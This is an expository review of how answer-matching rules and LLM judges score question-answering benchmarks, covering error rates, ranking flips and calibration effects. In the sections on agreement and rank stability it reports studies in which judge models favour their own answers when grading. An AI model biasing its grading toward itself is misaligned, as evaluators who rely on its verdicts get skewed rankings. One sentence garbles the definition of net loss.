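PEDANTS matches answers using three logistic regressions, which are simple classifiers. One predicts the type of question (who, when, where and so on) and another predicts which matching rule applies. The third uses these predictions, the words of the question and answers, and token F1, precision and recall to predict whether the answers match. "Joseph Biden" against "Joe Biden" has a token F1 of 0.5, and so does "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021". PEDANTS accepts the name because the question asks who and the alias rule applies, but rejects the date because the question asks when. For training data, the researchers wrote a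 few examples by hand, had GPT-4 generate more, and had it label Bulian and colleagues' 9,090 examples with question types and rules.

The attraction is the cost. The table gives Li and colleagues' figures from 2024 for scoring 10,000 answers.

| Matcher | Time | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 3 seconds | ordinary processor |
| PEDANTS | 1 minute | ordinary processor |
| BEM-style classifier | 5 minutes | one graphics processor |
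| GPT-4 as judge | 2 hours 20 minutes | about $120 in fees |
| Prometheus 2, an open judge model | nearly 19 hours | one graphics processor |

Li and colleagues still rate GPT-4 as the most reliable of these, with PEDANTS next. PEDANTS's vocabulary is limited to the words in its training data, so it may treat "cold" and "chilly" as unrelated. By contrast, the BEM-style classifier often gives a high score to "apple" against "pear", "king" against "queen" and "left" against "right", because words of the same kind have similar numerical representations.

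### What a judge prompt contains

A model judge needs no training data. The evaluator writes the matching rule as a prompt in ordinary language. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calls the prompt that OpenAI published with its SimpleQA benchmark the de facto standard for question answering. That prompt opens with the task, gives worked examples of each verdict with reasons, lists special cases, and ends with the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. The judge replies with one letter for correct, incorrect or not attempted.

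Most of the worked examples concern the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha:

| Candidate, in substance | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'd have to check | correct |
| Both names, with full names and birth dates | correct |
| Malia | incorrect |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | incorrect |
| Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | incorrect |
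| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | not attempted |
| I don't know | not attempted |

A hedged answer still counts as correct if it commits to the right names, but a list of alternatives does not. Answering only "Malia" is incorrect, while giving that name and admitting that the other is missing counts as not attempted. Neither answer adds to accuracy, but an evaluator who counts errors separately from abstentions will score them differently.

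A judge with only two labels can't distinguish a reply that gives no answer from one that gives a wrong answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025) gave their judge six worked examples, the passage and two labels. When a model replied that the passage didn't mention where someone's mother was buried, the judge marked the reply incorrect, as it would have marked a wrong burial place.

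Some questions need a verdict for partly right answers. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, ask about facts on which published sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's birth date, reported as both 26 and 27 August 1910. Their judge has to:

- identify exactly what the question asks for, for example a birth date and not a baptism date;
- check whether the answer covers each reference;
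- record any material contradiction, meaning a value outside the references that the answer clearly endorses;
- give no credit if there is a contradiction or no reference is covered, full credit if all are covered, and partial credit otherwise.

A model might answer, "Sources give 26 or 27 August, but it was really 28 August." This answer mentions both reference dates but gets no credit because it endorses a third. If the evaluator deleted the clause about contradictions, it would get full credit.

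A judge prompt's rule about numbers can also change which answers count as correct. The SimpleQA prompt requires a number to be right to the last significant figure of the reference. With "120k" as the reference, 115k and 124k are correct and 113k is incorrect. Under the second PEDANTS rule, which requires exact numbers, 124k would be incorrect too. The SimpleQA prompt is also inconsistent. A later example accepts "1.75" for a height of "1.73 m" because the question already specifies metres. That justifies leaving out the unit but not getting the number wrong, so a judge could reasonably follow either the rule or the example.

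### How closely judges agree with people

Good model judges now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Pan and colleagues had three graduate annotators grade answers from four frontier models using the same three-way criteria as their model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the results from August 2026.

| Model that answered | Full credit from people | Full credit from judge | Agreement | Kappa |
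|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 92.8% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8% | 38.8% | 92.6% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 41.9% | 90.1% | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.2% | 36.1% | 93.4% | 0.88 |

The judge gave full credit slightly more often than the annotators did for all four models, by 1.4 points on average. The largest gap, 2.0 points, was on the judge's own answers, which could reflect a mild preference for them or chance. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 7–10% of answers, far more than the gap in full credit, because some disagreements cancel out and others are only about whether an answer deserves partial credit or none. As with token F1, the cancelling helps average scores but not calibration.

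Older open models vary much more as judges. Ho and colleagues tested three on the 1,288 hand-judged answers described earlier. The correlation with human verdicts averaged 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.65 for Mistral 7B. Even Mistral 7B's verdicts correlated far better with human verdicts than exact match or token F1 did.

Despite that margin, the judges are not interchangeable. The same three scored an early Mistral model's answers on Quoref, a reading benchmark, at 57.9%, 80.5% and 65.6% accuracy respectively. Two papers that both report "accuracy by model judge" could differ by more than 20 points on identical answers.

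A smaller judge model from a newer family can come very close to a larger one. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) used Qwen3 4B as the judge after comparing it with the 235-billion-parameter version in preliminary experiments. The two differed by 1.4% in judgement accuracy on average, and the small model was usually stricter, especially on less obvious rewordings. This is good evidence that the small model can replace the large one as judge, but it doesn't show how often either is right. Saparina and Lapata took their prompt from Sun and colleagues, who found 98% agreement with people in 2024, before either Qwen3 model existed.

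Agreement and correlation also do not show whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Lee and colleagues could compare these errors directly because they knew in advance which answers should pass. They gave thirteen judges 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with one candidate answer that matched the reference and one that was plausible but wrong. The table shows five of the judges.

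| Judge | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.3% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 36.1% |

GPT-4o tends to be too strict, while Llama 3.1 8B accepts more than a third of the wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 72B was the best of the three judges in Ho and colleagues' comparison, but here it accepts one plausible wrong answer in six. The results probably differ because the wrong answers in Ho and colleagues' comparison came from models that were given the passage, whereas GPT-5 wrote these ones to be tempting. A judge that appears reliable on one set of wrong answers may therefore not be reliable on another.

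### Too lenient on additions, too strict on punctuation

Model judges have difficulty grading answers that contain more than the reference answer. In one of Ho and colleagues' examples, the question is what profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, and the reference is "actor". A model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The human annotator rejected this because the two men didn't share all of those professions, but the judge accepted it. On the 72 answers about jobs, the judge's correlation with human verdicts was 0.35, compared with 0.90 on numbers and 0.86 on names.

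The usual prompt makes this kind of error likely. In the SimpleQA examples, an answer with the right names and extra birth dates is graded correct because it includes the reference and doesn't contradict it. The dates in that example are right, but wrong dates wouldn't contradict a reference that contains only names either. A long answer can therefore get full marks despite several false claims. That is acceptable if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model knew the names, but it's a flaw when counting hallucinations, and containment has the same flaw. A more capable judge won't fix it, because the judge is already following the prompt.

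Judges can be lenient about missing detail too. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted "2018" when the reference was "March 25, 2018", and treated "Central Germany" and "Western Europe" as equivalent.

Prometheus 2, the open judge in the cost table, was by contrast stricter than people about trivial differences in short answers. Its developers had trained it to grade long ones. It often rejected "No." when the reference was "No". When the question was how many albums Talking Heads had recorded by November 1980, it gave "four" a low rating because the reference was "four albums". Exact match, with its usual cleaning steps, would have accepted "No." at no cost. A model trained for judging isn't necessarily better at matching answers than a general one, and it may have been trained to judge a different kind of answer.

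### When the judge overrules the reference

A model judge is supposed to compare a candidate answer with the reference, but it also has its own answer to the question. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when that answer conflicts with the reference. They took questions from four datasets and swapped each reference for a wrong one. Each question had one candidate that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the swapped one. A judge that follows instructions should accept the candidate that agrees with the reference in the prompt, whether that reference is the original or the swapped one.

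They swapped the reference answer in two main ways. A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the dataset. For the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who wasn't a footballer. A plausible swap uses a reasonable mistake, such as Jens Lehmann. The table shows how many points of accuracy each judge lost after the swaps.

| Judge | Natural Questions, random | Natural Questions, plausible | Science questions, random |
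|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Each figure averages over candidates that should pass and candidates that should fail, which hides how badly GPT-4o did on the first kind. It accepted 94.5% of matching candidates with the original references, but only 26.8% after a random swap. It still rejected 91.7% of the candidates that didn't match, so it behaved roughly as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true. The reasoning version of Qwen3 accepted 98.2% of the candidates that matched the swapped reference, but it also accepted 16.4% of the true candidates that didn't match it.

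Several results suggest that the judge's own knowledge causes the loss. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own answer, the loss almost disappeared. The loss was larger when the swapped-in name belonged to a famous person, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Bigger judges within a model family didn't do consistently better.

Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o. An added instruction to grade by the reference alone, even if it differed from the model's own knowledge, cut the loss on random swaps from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict cut the loss on plausible swaps from 13.0 to 8.1 points but raised the loss on random swaps from 37.3 to 40.3. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the swapped reference was Bing Russell. GPT-4o accepted the candidate "Bing Russell"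 under the standard prompt. When asked to reason first, it gave Shere Khan as the correct answer and marked the candidate incorrect. An older judge prompt, by Kamalloo and colleagues, raised the loss on plausible swaps to 22.9 points.

Random swaps produce absurd references, and a careful person asked to mark "Bing Russell" as correct might well object too. Plausible swaps are closer to what real benchmarks contain, and they cause much smaller losses. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset. The failure is therefore serious for evaluations that used GPT-4o or an open model without reasoning as the judge, which include a good deal of published work, and much less serious for those that used a stronger judge.

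It also matters most when references deliberately depart from common knowledge, as in tests with fictional or altered facts. Updated references may also cause problems. If the reference for Apple's chief executive now says John Ternus, a judge whose training data ended before September 2026 might reject "John Ternus" in favour of Tim Cook. The smaller losses on fast-changing facts suggest that judges rely less on what they learned in training for such facts. A judge that overrules an outdated reference can be factually right, so the prompt should specify whether the reference or the facts take priority.

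### Which answers suit a judge

Model judges work best when a correct answer can take too many forms to list beforehand, as with explanations, descriptions, answers inside full sentences, or answers with several parts. A judge can use the question to decide which details matter, and one prompt can serve several datasets. Small errors by the judge are acceptable on such answers because the realistic alternatives are a string rule, which may miss a large share of the correct answers, and human annotation, which is slow and expensive.

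The objections are stronger when the answers are short and regular, as with the property questions in ReCoQA, where exact match was the more reliable rule. A judge also costs more, gives no readable explanation of its verdicts, and may change when its provider updates the model, which makes earlier scores impossible to reproduce. A classifier such as BEM or PEDANTS keeps scores reproducible because its weights stay fixed, and it is fast enough to run at every step of training. It suits short answers that resemble the ones it was trained on. Taking a vote among several judges may help less than it seems, because models with similar training can agree for the same wrong reason, as Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) argue in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*.

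Evaluators can combine exact matching with a model judge. Ho and colleagues accepted every exact match, sent only the remaining answers to the judge, and got nearly the same scores as when the judge graded everything. This saves money and, for short answers, prevents the judge from rejecting a candidate identical to the reference.

Li and colleagues examined 45 responses from *Jeopardy!* contestants on which all the matchers they tested disagreed with the show's experts. One clue asked which capital the anarchist Peter Kropotkin had written about in a nineteenth-century encyclopaedia-style entry. The reference answer was Moscow, but the contestant said Saint Petersburg. The experts accepted the answer because Russia had moved its capital from one city to the other during Kropotkin's lifetime.

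## What the rule does to accuracy and model rankings

When a matching rule rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones, its effect on a model's accuracy score is easy to calculate. Whether it changes which model ranks first depends on how evenly the rule's errors are spread across the models.

### From error rates to measured accuracy

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly. The rule rejects a share *r* of those correct answers, so they contribute *a*(1 − *r*) to the score. The remaining 1 − *a* of the answers are wrong, but the rule accepts a share *f* of them, which adds (1 − *a*)*f*. Measured accuracy *m* is the sum:

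*m* = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f* = *f* + *a*(1 − *r* − *f*)

If a rule accepts a fraction *f* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *r* of correct ones, a model that gets everything wrong scores *f* and a perfect model scores 1 − *r*. When *r* is 20%, a perfect model scores 80%, so a benchmark on which the best models level off at 80% may be unable to show further improvement.

A model's true accuracy determines which error distorts its score more. A hypothetical rule with *r* = 10% and *f* = 5% would give a model with 95% true accuracy a score of 85.75%, and nearly all of the discrepancy would come from false rejections. The same rule would give a model with 5% true accuracy a score of 9.25%, almost double the true figure, and more than half of that score would come from wrong answers. False acceptances are therefore the main concern on a hard new benchmark, and false rejections on one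 that models have nearly solved.

Now take two models, A and B, and suppose the rule has the same *r* and *f* for both. Subtracting one score from the other gives

*m*(A) − *m*(B) = (1 − *r* − *f*) × (*a*(A) − *a*(B)).

As long as *r* + *f* is below 1, the better model still scores higher, but the rule shrinks the gap. With *r* = 30% and *f* = 5%, a true lead of 10 points becomes 6.5. At *r* + *f* = 1, the rule accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so every model gets the same score. Above 1, the ranking reverses. Rules in actual use rarely get near that point, so a bad rule is not enough to reverse a ranking.

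### What a flip requires

The rates *r* and *f* depend on both the rule and the model, because they are averages over one model's answers. Exact match, for example, has a higher *r* for a model that writes full sentences than for one that writes bare names. Two models that write in the same style can also have different rates if one is good at names and the other at dates.

So give each model its own rates, and suppose A is truly better. The rule puts B first when

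*a*(A)(1 − *r*(A)) + (1 − *a*(A))*f*(A) < *a*(B)(1 − *r*(B)) + (1 − *a*(B))*f*(B).

This is easier to use in terms of net loss, *a* − *m*, where *a* is what a model loses through false rejections and *m* is what it gains through false acceptances. The order of A and B flips when A's net loss exceeds B's by more than A's true lead.

When two models have similar accuracy, a small difference in how often the rule rejects their correct answers can reverse their ranking. Suppose A's true accuracy is 75% and B's is 73%, *f* is zero for both, and the rule rejects 27% of B's correct answers. B scores higher than A if the rule rejects more than about 29% of A's correct answers.

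The other possible cause is sampling noise. Even a perfect rule sometimes ranks the worse model first on a small test, and an imperfect rule makes this more likely because it shrinks the measured gap between the models without shrinking the noise much. In an invented example, two models have true accuracies of 75% and 70%, and each answers its own random sample of 300 questions. The worse model comes out ahead about 8% of the time with a perfect rule and about 20% of the time with *r* = 30% and *f* = 0 for both models. A larger test makes this kind of flip less likely, but won't correct one caused by unequal error rates.

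### How exact match hid the best of twelve systems

Kamalloo and colleagues ranked twelve systems on the same 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two of the systems were InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, with different prompts. The zero-shot version was given only the question, while the few-shot version was also given 64 example questions with short answers. The other ten, including EMDR², searched Wikipedia for passages and based their answers on them.

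| System | Exact match | BEM | Model judge | People | *r* of exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 71.4% | 0.82 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 75.8% | 0.55 |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 64.5% | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.27 |

The last column follows from the formula. The researchers computed the human scores by adding every answer that people accepted to the original reference list. Any answer that matched an original reference therefore counts as correct, so exact match has *f* = 0. The formula then reduces to *m* = *a*(1 − *r*), which gives *r* = 1 − *m*/*a*. For few-shot InstructGPT, *r* is 1 − 33.9/75.8, or 0.55.

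People ranked few-shot InstructGPT first, but exact match ranked it eleventh and rejected 55% of the model's correct answers. At that rate, the model would have scored about 45% even if it had answered every question correctly, 8 points behind EMDR². At its actual accuracy, it would have stayed ahead of EMDR² only if exact match had rejected fewer than 30% of its correct answers.

The human lead is small, 228 correct answers to 220, and could easily be luck. It is safer to conclude that exact match turned a near tie into a 19-point deficit.

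Exact match ranked the ten retrieval systems, whose false rejection rates all lie between 0.22 and 0.31, much more as people did. For those ten alone, the published scores give a rank correlation (τ) with people's rankings of about 0.65, against 0.23 for all twelve systems. Of the 24 pairs that exact match ordered the opposite way from people, 17 involved one of the InstructGPT versions. As the formula predicts, exact match ranked systems with similar error rates fairly well but badly misranked the two InstructGPT versions, which wrote their answers differently.

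Looser rules came closer to the human ranking of all twelve models. Token F1 reached a τ of 0.37, and BEM reached 0.70, close to the model judge's 0.75. Partial credit helped only a little, since F1 still ranked both InstructGPT versions at the bottom.

Kamalloo and colleagues also tested seven of the systems on questions from the 2002 TREC evaluation, with regular expressions as references, and compared them with the systems that had competed that year. Both versions of InstructGPT beat the best 2002 system when humans judged the answers, but neither did when the answers were scored by regular expressions, BEM or the model judge. The order of the other modern systems was the same under all four methods.

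### A judge with the opposite error

On the Natural Questions sample, the model judge mistakenly ranked zero-shot InstructGPT first of the twelve systems, 9.3 points ahead of the few-shot version. People had put the few-shot version 4.4 points ahead of the zero-shot one.

Zero-shot InstructGPT tended to write long statements with extra detail, some of it invented. People marked 86 of its answers wrong. Of these, 47 contained claims the researchers couldn't trace to any source, and the judge had accepted 30 of the 47. The judge therefore accepted at least 35% of this system's wrong answers, and more if it accepted any of the other 39.

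Those 30 answers account for most of the reversal. Without them, the judge would have accepted 202 zero-shot answers and 204 few-shot answers, correctly ranking the few-shot version higher, but by only two answers. The rest of the discrepancy comes from correct answers that the judge rejected. It must have rejected at least 24 of the few-shot version's 228 correct answers. When the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge, it accepted only 9 of the 47 unsupported answers, but it gave the two versions equal scores.

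### One order on trivia, another on search queries

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison with many more questions. Five systems answered 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, and 1,938 from TriviaQA. DPR+FiD is a retrieval system that gives short answers, and the other four are early chatbots and language models. In the table, "string" is the string-matching score, and *r* comes from the recall figures in the paper's appendix.

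| System | Natural Questions: people | String | *r* | TriviaQA: people | String | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD | 68.9% | 59.2% | 15% | 81.5% | 73.5% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 50.7% | 23% | 78.4% | 71.0% | 10% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0% | 57.9% | 24% | 84.5% | 76.7% | 9% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8% | 61.8% | 22% | 90.2% | 82.1% | 9% |
| Bing Chat | 79.9% | 65.4% | 20% | 89.6% | 81.6% | 10% |

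On TriviaQA, the false rejection rates of the five systems are almost identical, and string matching ranks them in the same order as people do. On Natural Questions, the rate is clearly lower for DPR+FiD, and string matching reverses the order of one pair. ChatGPT-3.5 has a true lead of 4.1 points over DPR+FiD, but string matching lowers its accuracy by a net 15.1 points, compared with 9.7 for DPR+FiD, so it ends up 1.3 points behind.

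The "string" column also mixes two rules, exact match for DPR+FiD and containment for the four systems that write longer answers. Although containment is looser, it rejected a larger share of ChatGPT-3.5's correct answers than exact match did of DPR+FiD's. This lowered ChatGPT-3.5's score, but containment offset some of the loss by accepting nearly 9% of its wrong answers, while exact match accepted less than 1% of DPR+FiD's.

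The paper gives the human scores twice, and the two versions differ. In a second table, which compares how different evaluators rank the systems, ChatGPT-3.5 has a human score of 63.0% on Natural Questions instead of 73.0%. With the lower figure, people and string matching both rank DPR+FiD above ChatGPT-3.5, so the ranking no longer flips. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because the paper's precision and recall for string matching imply a human score of about 73%. On TriviaQA, string matching ranked the systems in the same order as people did by either set of human scores, although Wang and colleagues write that no automatic method did so.

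Their model judge, GPT-3.5, erred in the opposite direction from the one in the Kamalloo study. On Natural Questions, it ranked Bing Chat last and DPR+FiD first, whereas people ranked Bing Chat first. It rejected 35% of Bing Chat's correct answers but only 6% of DPR+FiD's, which the researchers attribute to the extra information and unusual formatting in Bing Chat's replies. Prompting the judge to reason step by step raised its agreement with people on Bing Chat's answers from 69.5% to 80.4%, but lowered it on DPR+FiD's from 93.6% to 90.2%. Rewording a judge's prompt can therefore change which systems its judgments favour.

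### Answer matching against multiple choice

Multiple choice avoids the matching problem by listing the possible answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gave models only the question and used a second model to decide whether each free-form answer matched the correct option.

A rule-based program could check free answers to hard problems from MATH, so its verdicts served as the reference for comparing other grading methods. Agreement with those verdicts was measured by Scott's π, a statistic much like kappa. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97, while multiple choice reached 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements between multiple choice and the program, the model got credit on multiple choice although its free answer was wrong.

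Showing the model one option at a time and asking whether that option was correct gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43. The overall accuracy was nearly right even though the method often gave credit on the wrong questions.

The researchers then repeated the test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro. They graded about 800 free answers by hand for each and kept only the questions that have a single answer and make sense without the options, which left 126 from GPQA-Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro. Without the options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best models of the time scored about 60%. Blind guessing can't explain the whole drop, because a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score only 70%. The options must also help models recognise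 or work out the answer. A classifier that the researchers trained on the options without the questions scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%.

The rankings of the 17 models also changed. Proprietary chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise, while a few open models fell sharply, including R1-Distill Llama 70B on MMLU-Pro and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Replacing the matcher with either of two others barely affected the order.

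These changes are partly due to the matching rule and partly due to the models answering a different kind of question. Recognising the right answer is a skill too, and some models may be better at it than at producing one. Chandak and colleagues make a good case that free answers are closer to how people use these models, but a drop in rank here doesn't show that the multiple-choice score was wrong.

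### Changing the judge usually moves scores more than ranks

Recent studies mostly find that swapping one capable judge for another changes models' scores but has little effect on their ranking. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, compares two judges' verdicts on the same 9,874 checklist items. Qwen passed 88.0% and DeepSeek 82.1%. Qwen was generally more lenient, passing 648 of the 715 items on which they disagreed. On a smaller set of tasks, the researchers ranked seven models with three judges. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.95, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, and most of the changes were swaps between neighbouring models.

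*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning, compared five judges. The average correlation between judges' estimates of model ability was 0.996. The largest change in rank between judges was five places, and none of the top eight configurations moved more than three. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2% on a set of mathematics problems, depending on the judge, but every judge scored it above the other two models.

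Under the formula, if one judge is more lenient than another by about the same amount for every model, the scores shift together and the ranking stays the same. However, none of these comparisons used human labels, so they can't rule out an error that the judges share.

Changing the rule sometimes shifts some models' scores more than others. In *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), three judges regraded the answers from three models that a string rule had left undecided. Their verdicts differed by 3.4 to 9.3 points depending on the model, which could easily reverse the ranking of two models with close scores. The risk is greater if each model grades itself. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that can read images graded one another's conversations. The average score a judge gave ranged from 0.404 to 0.720, so ranking models by their own grades would largely reflect how lenient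 they are. Even after adjusting for leniency and answer quality, the study found that every model favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 points for the weakest model.

Random variation in a model's answers may affect its ranking more than inconsistency in the judge's verdicts. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) compared the variation between repeated answers to one question with the variation between repeated verdicts on one answer. The variation between answers was about 1.6 to 3.1 times as large, so extra answers from the model would steady its ranking more than extra verdicts from the judge would.

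### Switching between a string rule and a judge

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) scored twelve models' answers to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation in two ways. A strict string-matching rule accepted exact matches, close word matches and answers with the same numbers. The other method used a small model, phi4-mini, as the judge, except on yes/no questions, where both methods used string matching. The Spearman correlation between the two model rankings was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with only twelve models.

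Gemini 2.5 Pro came tenth under the strict rule and first according to the judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last under the strict rule and joint seventh according to the judge. When Pall accepted an answer if either method did, DeepSeek-R1-Distill tied for first, because the judge graded 99 of its answers that had failed the strict rule and accepted 93. This combined rule can only raise scores, and a model benefits from every mistake the judge makes in its favour.

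If each rule had the same error rates for all twelve models, both would give the true order, apart from noise. At least one rule's error rates must therefore vary by model, but it isn't clear which rule's. The judge has only 3.8 billion parameters and agreed with a larger judge on 79.9% of a set of answers that both graded. Its scores for the twelve models span only 7.6 points, so fairly small errors could reorder them. Answer length, an obvious possible cause of the strict failures, didn't predict which ones the judge overturned once Pall had accounted for the model and the type of question.

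*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that the same outputs from one model scored 0.3% by exact match and 80.0% by a rule that checks only how the answer begins. Across the eight models affected by differences in how the benchmarks read their answers, the median change was only 1.3 points. An average over models would make the problem look minor, although the matching rule determines whether one of them ranks last.

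Berriche and colleagues also found that two benchmarks that test whether models can name the group behind a cyberattack ranked ten models quite differently (τ = 0.24). One has a lenient rule that gives credit for aliases and related groups, while the other requires a strict match. The benchmarks also use different questions, so the matching rule probably doesn't fully explain the difference in rankings.

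### Regrading a leaderboard

Anyone who has kept the models' outputs can regrade them later with a better rule. In February 2025, Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* announced new mathematics scores for all 3,751 models submitted to its leaderboard, because the old checker had graded some of them wrongly. Regrading all the models at once at least keeps their scores comparable.

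A regrade can still change the order of models. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined updates to the grading code of τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents by checking the outcome of their actions. An announced update to the banking tasks reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. An update to the airline tasks, which the release notes listed but didn't flag as affecting scores, changed the verdict on 77 of 800 runs. It changed individual models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points and reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reader who compares an old score with a new one could mistake changes of this size for progress.

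### Which comparisons are most exposed

The greatest risk is in comparing models that write differently. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), an audit of benchmarks with images, changed only the fallback, which is what the code does when it can't find an answer letter in the response. This changed accuracy by up to 22 points on one benchmark but had no effect on three models that answered with a clean letter. An evaluator who tests only models that give terse answers will miss the problem, and the first model on the leaderboard that gives longer answers may get a score that mostly reflects the fallback.

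Comparing base models with chat models carries the same risk. A base model is trained only to continue text, so it tends to copy the short format of the examples in its prompt, and string rules then favour it over a wordier chat model. Settings that suit one-line answers can also hurt newer models before any matching. One cybersecurity benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues stops a response at the first line break. This cut Qwen3.6 off during its reasoning, before it had answered, and removing the limit raised its score by 85.9 points.

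Fine-tuning often changes how a model writes, so the matching rule can distort even comparisons of the same model before and after training. For example, a hypothetical model knows 60% of the answers both before and after training that only teaches it to answer briefly. If *r* falls from 40% to 10% and *f* stays at zero, measured accuracy rises from 36% to 54%. InstructGPT shows a similar effect without any training. Adding 64 examples to its prompt improved accuracy by 21.3 points by exact match, but by only 4.4 points by human judgment.

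Comparisons are much more reliable when the treatment doesn't change how the answers are written. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models took a graduate economics exam in which some questions included an irrelevant, misleading detail. The estimated effect of that detail was the same size under either of two judges. The detail was unlikely to change how a model wrote its final answer, so the judges' errors probably affected scores with and without it about equally.

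## What the rule does to calibration and hallucination detection

Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its measured accuracy. A matching rule that raises or lowers measured accuracy therefore changes the calibration error, even though the model's confidence stays the same.

### A calibrated model that looks overconfident

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of its answers and gets 80% of them right. A rule with *r* = 30% and *f* = 5% gives it a measured accuracy of 57%, so this perfectly calibrated model looks 23 points overconfident. Suppose another model states 75% confidence and gets only 60% right. A lenient rule with *r* = 2% and *f* = 35% gives it a measured accuracy of 72.8%, so its 15 points of overconfidence look like about 2. Both models are invented, but the lenient rule's error rates are similar to those of Llama 3.1 8B as a judge in the tests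 by Lee and colleagues.

If *c* is the average confidence, *a* the true accuracy and *m* the measured accuracy, then measured overconfidence is

*c* − *m* = (*c* − *a*) + *ar* − (1 − *a*)*f*.

The term in the first brackets is the real overconfidence. False rejections add to it and false acceptances hide some of it.

The size of the error also depends on the confidence level. Suppose a model is calibrated at every level, so that a share *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are right. Under the strict rule above, the share marked right would be *f* + *p*(1 − *r* − *f*), which is 11.5% at 10% confidence, 37.5% at 50% and 63.5% at 90%. The model would look close to calibrated at 10% confidence and badly overconfident at 90%. A developer who adjusted its confidence to fit these labels would make it report 57% confidence on answers that are right 80% of the time.

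### Calibration error under a second rule

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the calibration of two kinds of confidence: the probability a model states when asked, and the probability it assigns to the words of its answer (token confidence). They tested five open models on four datasets and scored each answer both by containment and by exact match.

Exact match lowered accuracy by 10.6 points. It changed the gap in calibration error between the two kinds of confidence by 0.181 in one setting but by only 0.005 in another. The settings differ in the text that precedes the answer when the researchers measure token confidence. After the question alone, token confidence averaged 0.149, usually below the model's accuracy. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and was always above the model's accuracy.

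That probably explains why the rule mattered so much more in one setting. If token confidence is too low and stated confidence is too high, the lower accuracy under a stricter rule reduces the calibration error of token confidence and increases that of stated confidence. The difference between the two errors then changes by nearly twice the loss in accuracy. If both kinds of confidence are too high, the stricter rule increases both errors by about the same amount, and the difference hardly changes.

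Accuracy also affected which prompt looked better. Token confidence was better calibrated after the original prompt than after the bare question in 8 of the 10 cases where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of the cases where it was below 50%. A matching rule that moves measured accuracy across 50% could therefore reverse the advice on which prompt to use.

The rule matters much less when a model gets nearly everything wrong, because false rejections can't create much apparent overconfidence when there are few correct answers to reject. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested six models on SimpleQA, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o-mini's own answers were 8.5% accurate, with a calibration error of 0.750. Even if the judge had rejected half of the model's correct answers, the true accuracy would be only about 17%, and most of the calibration error would remain.

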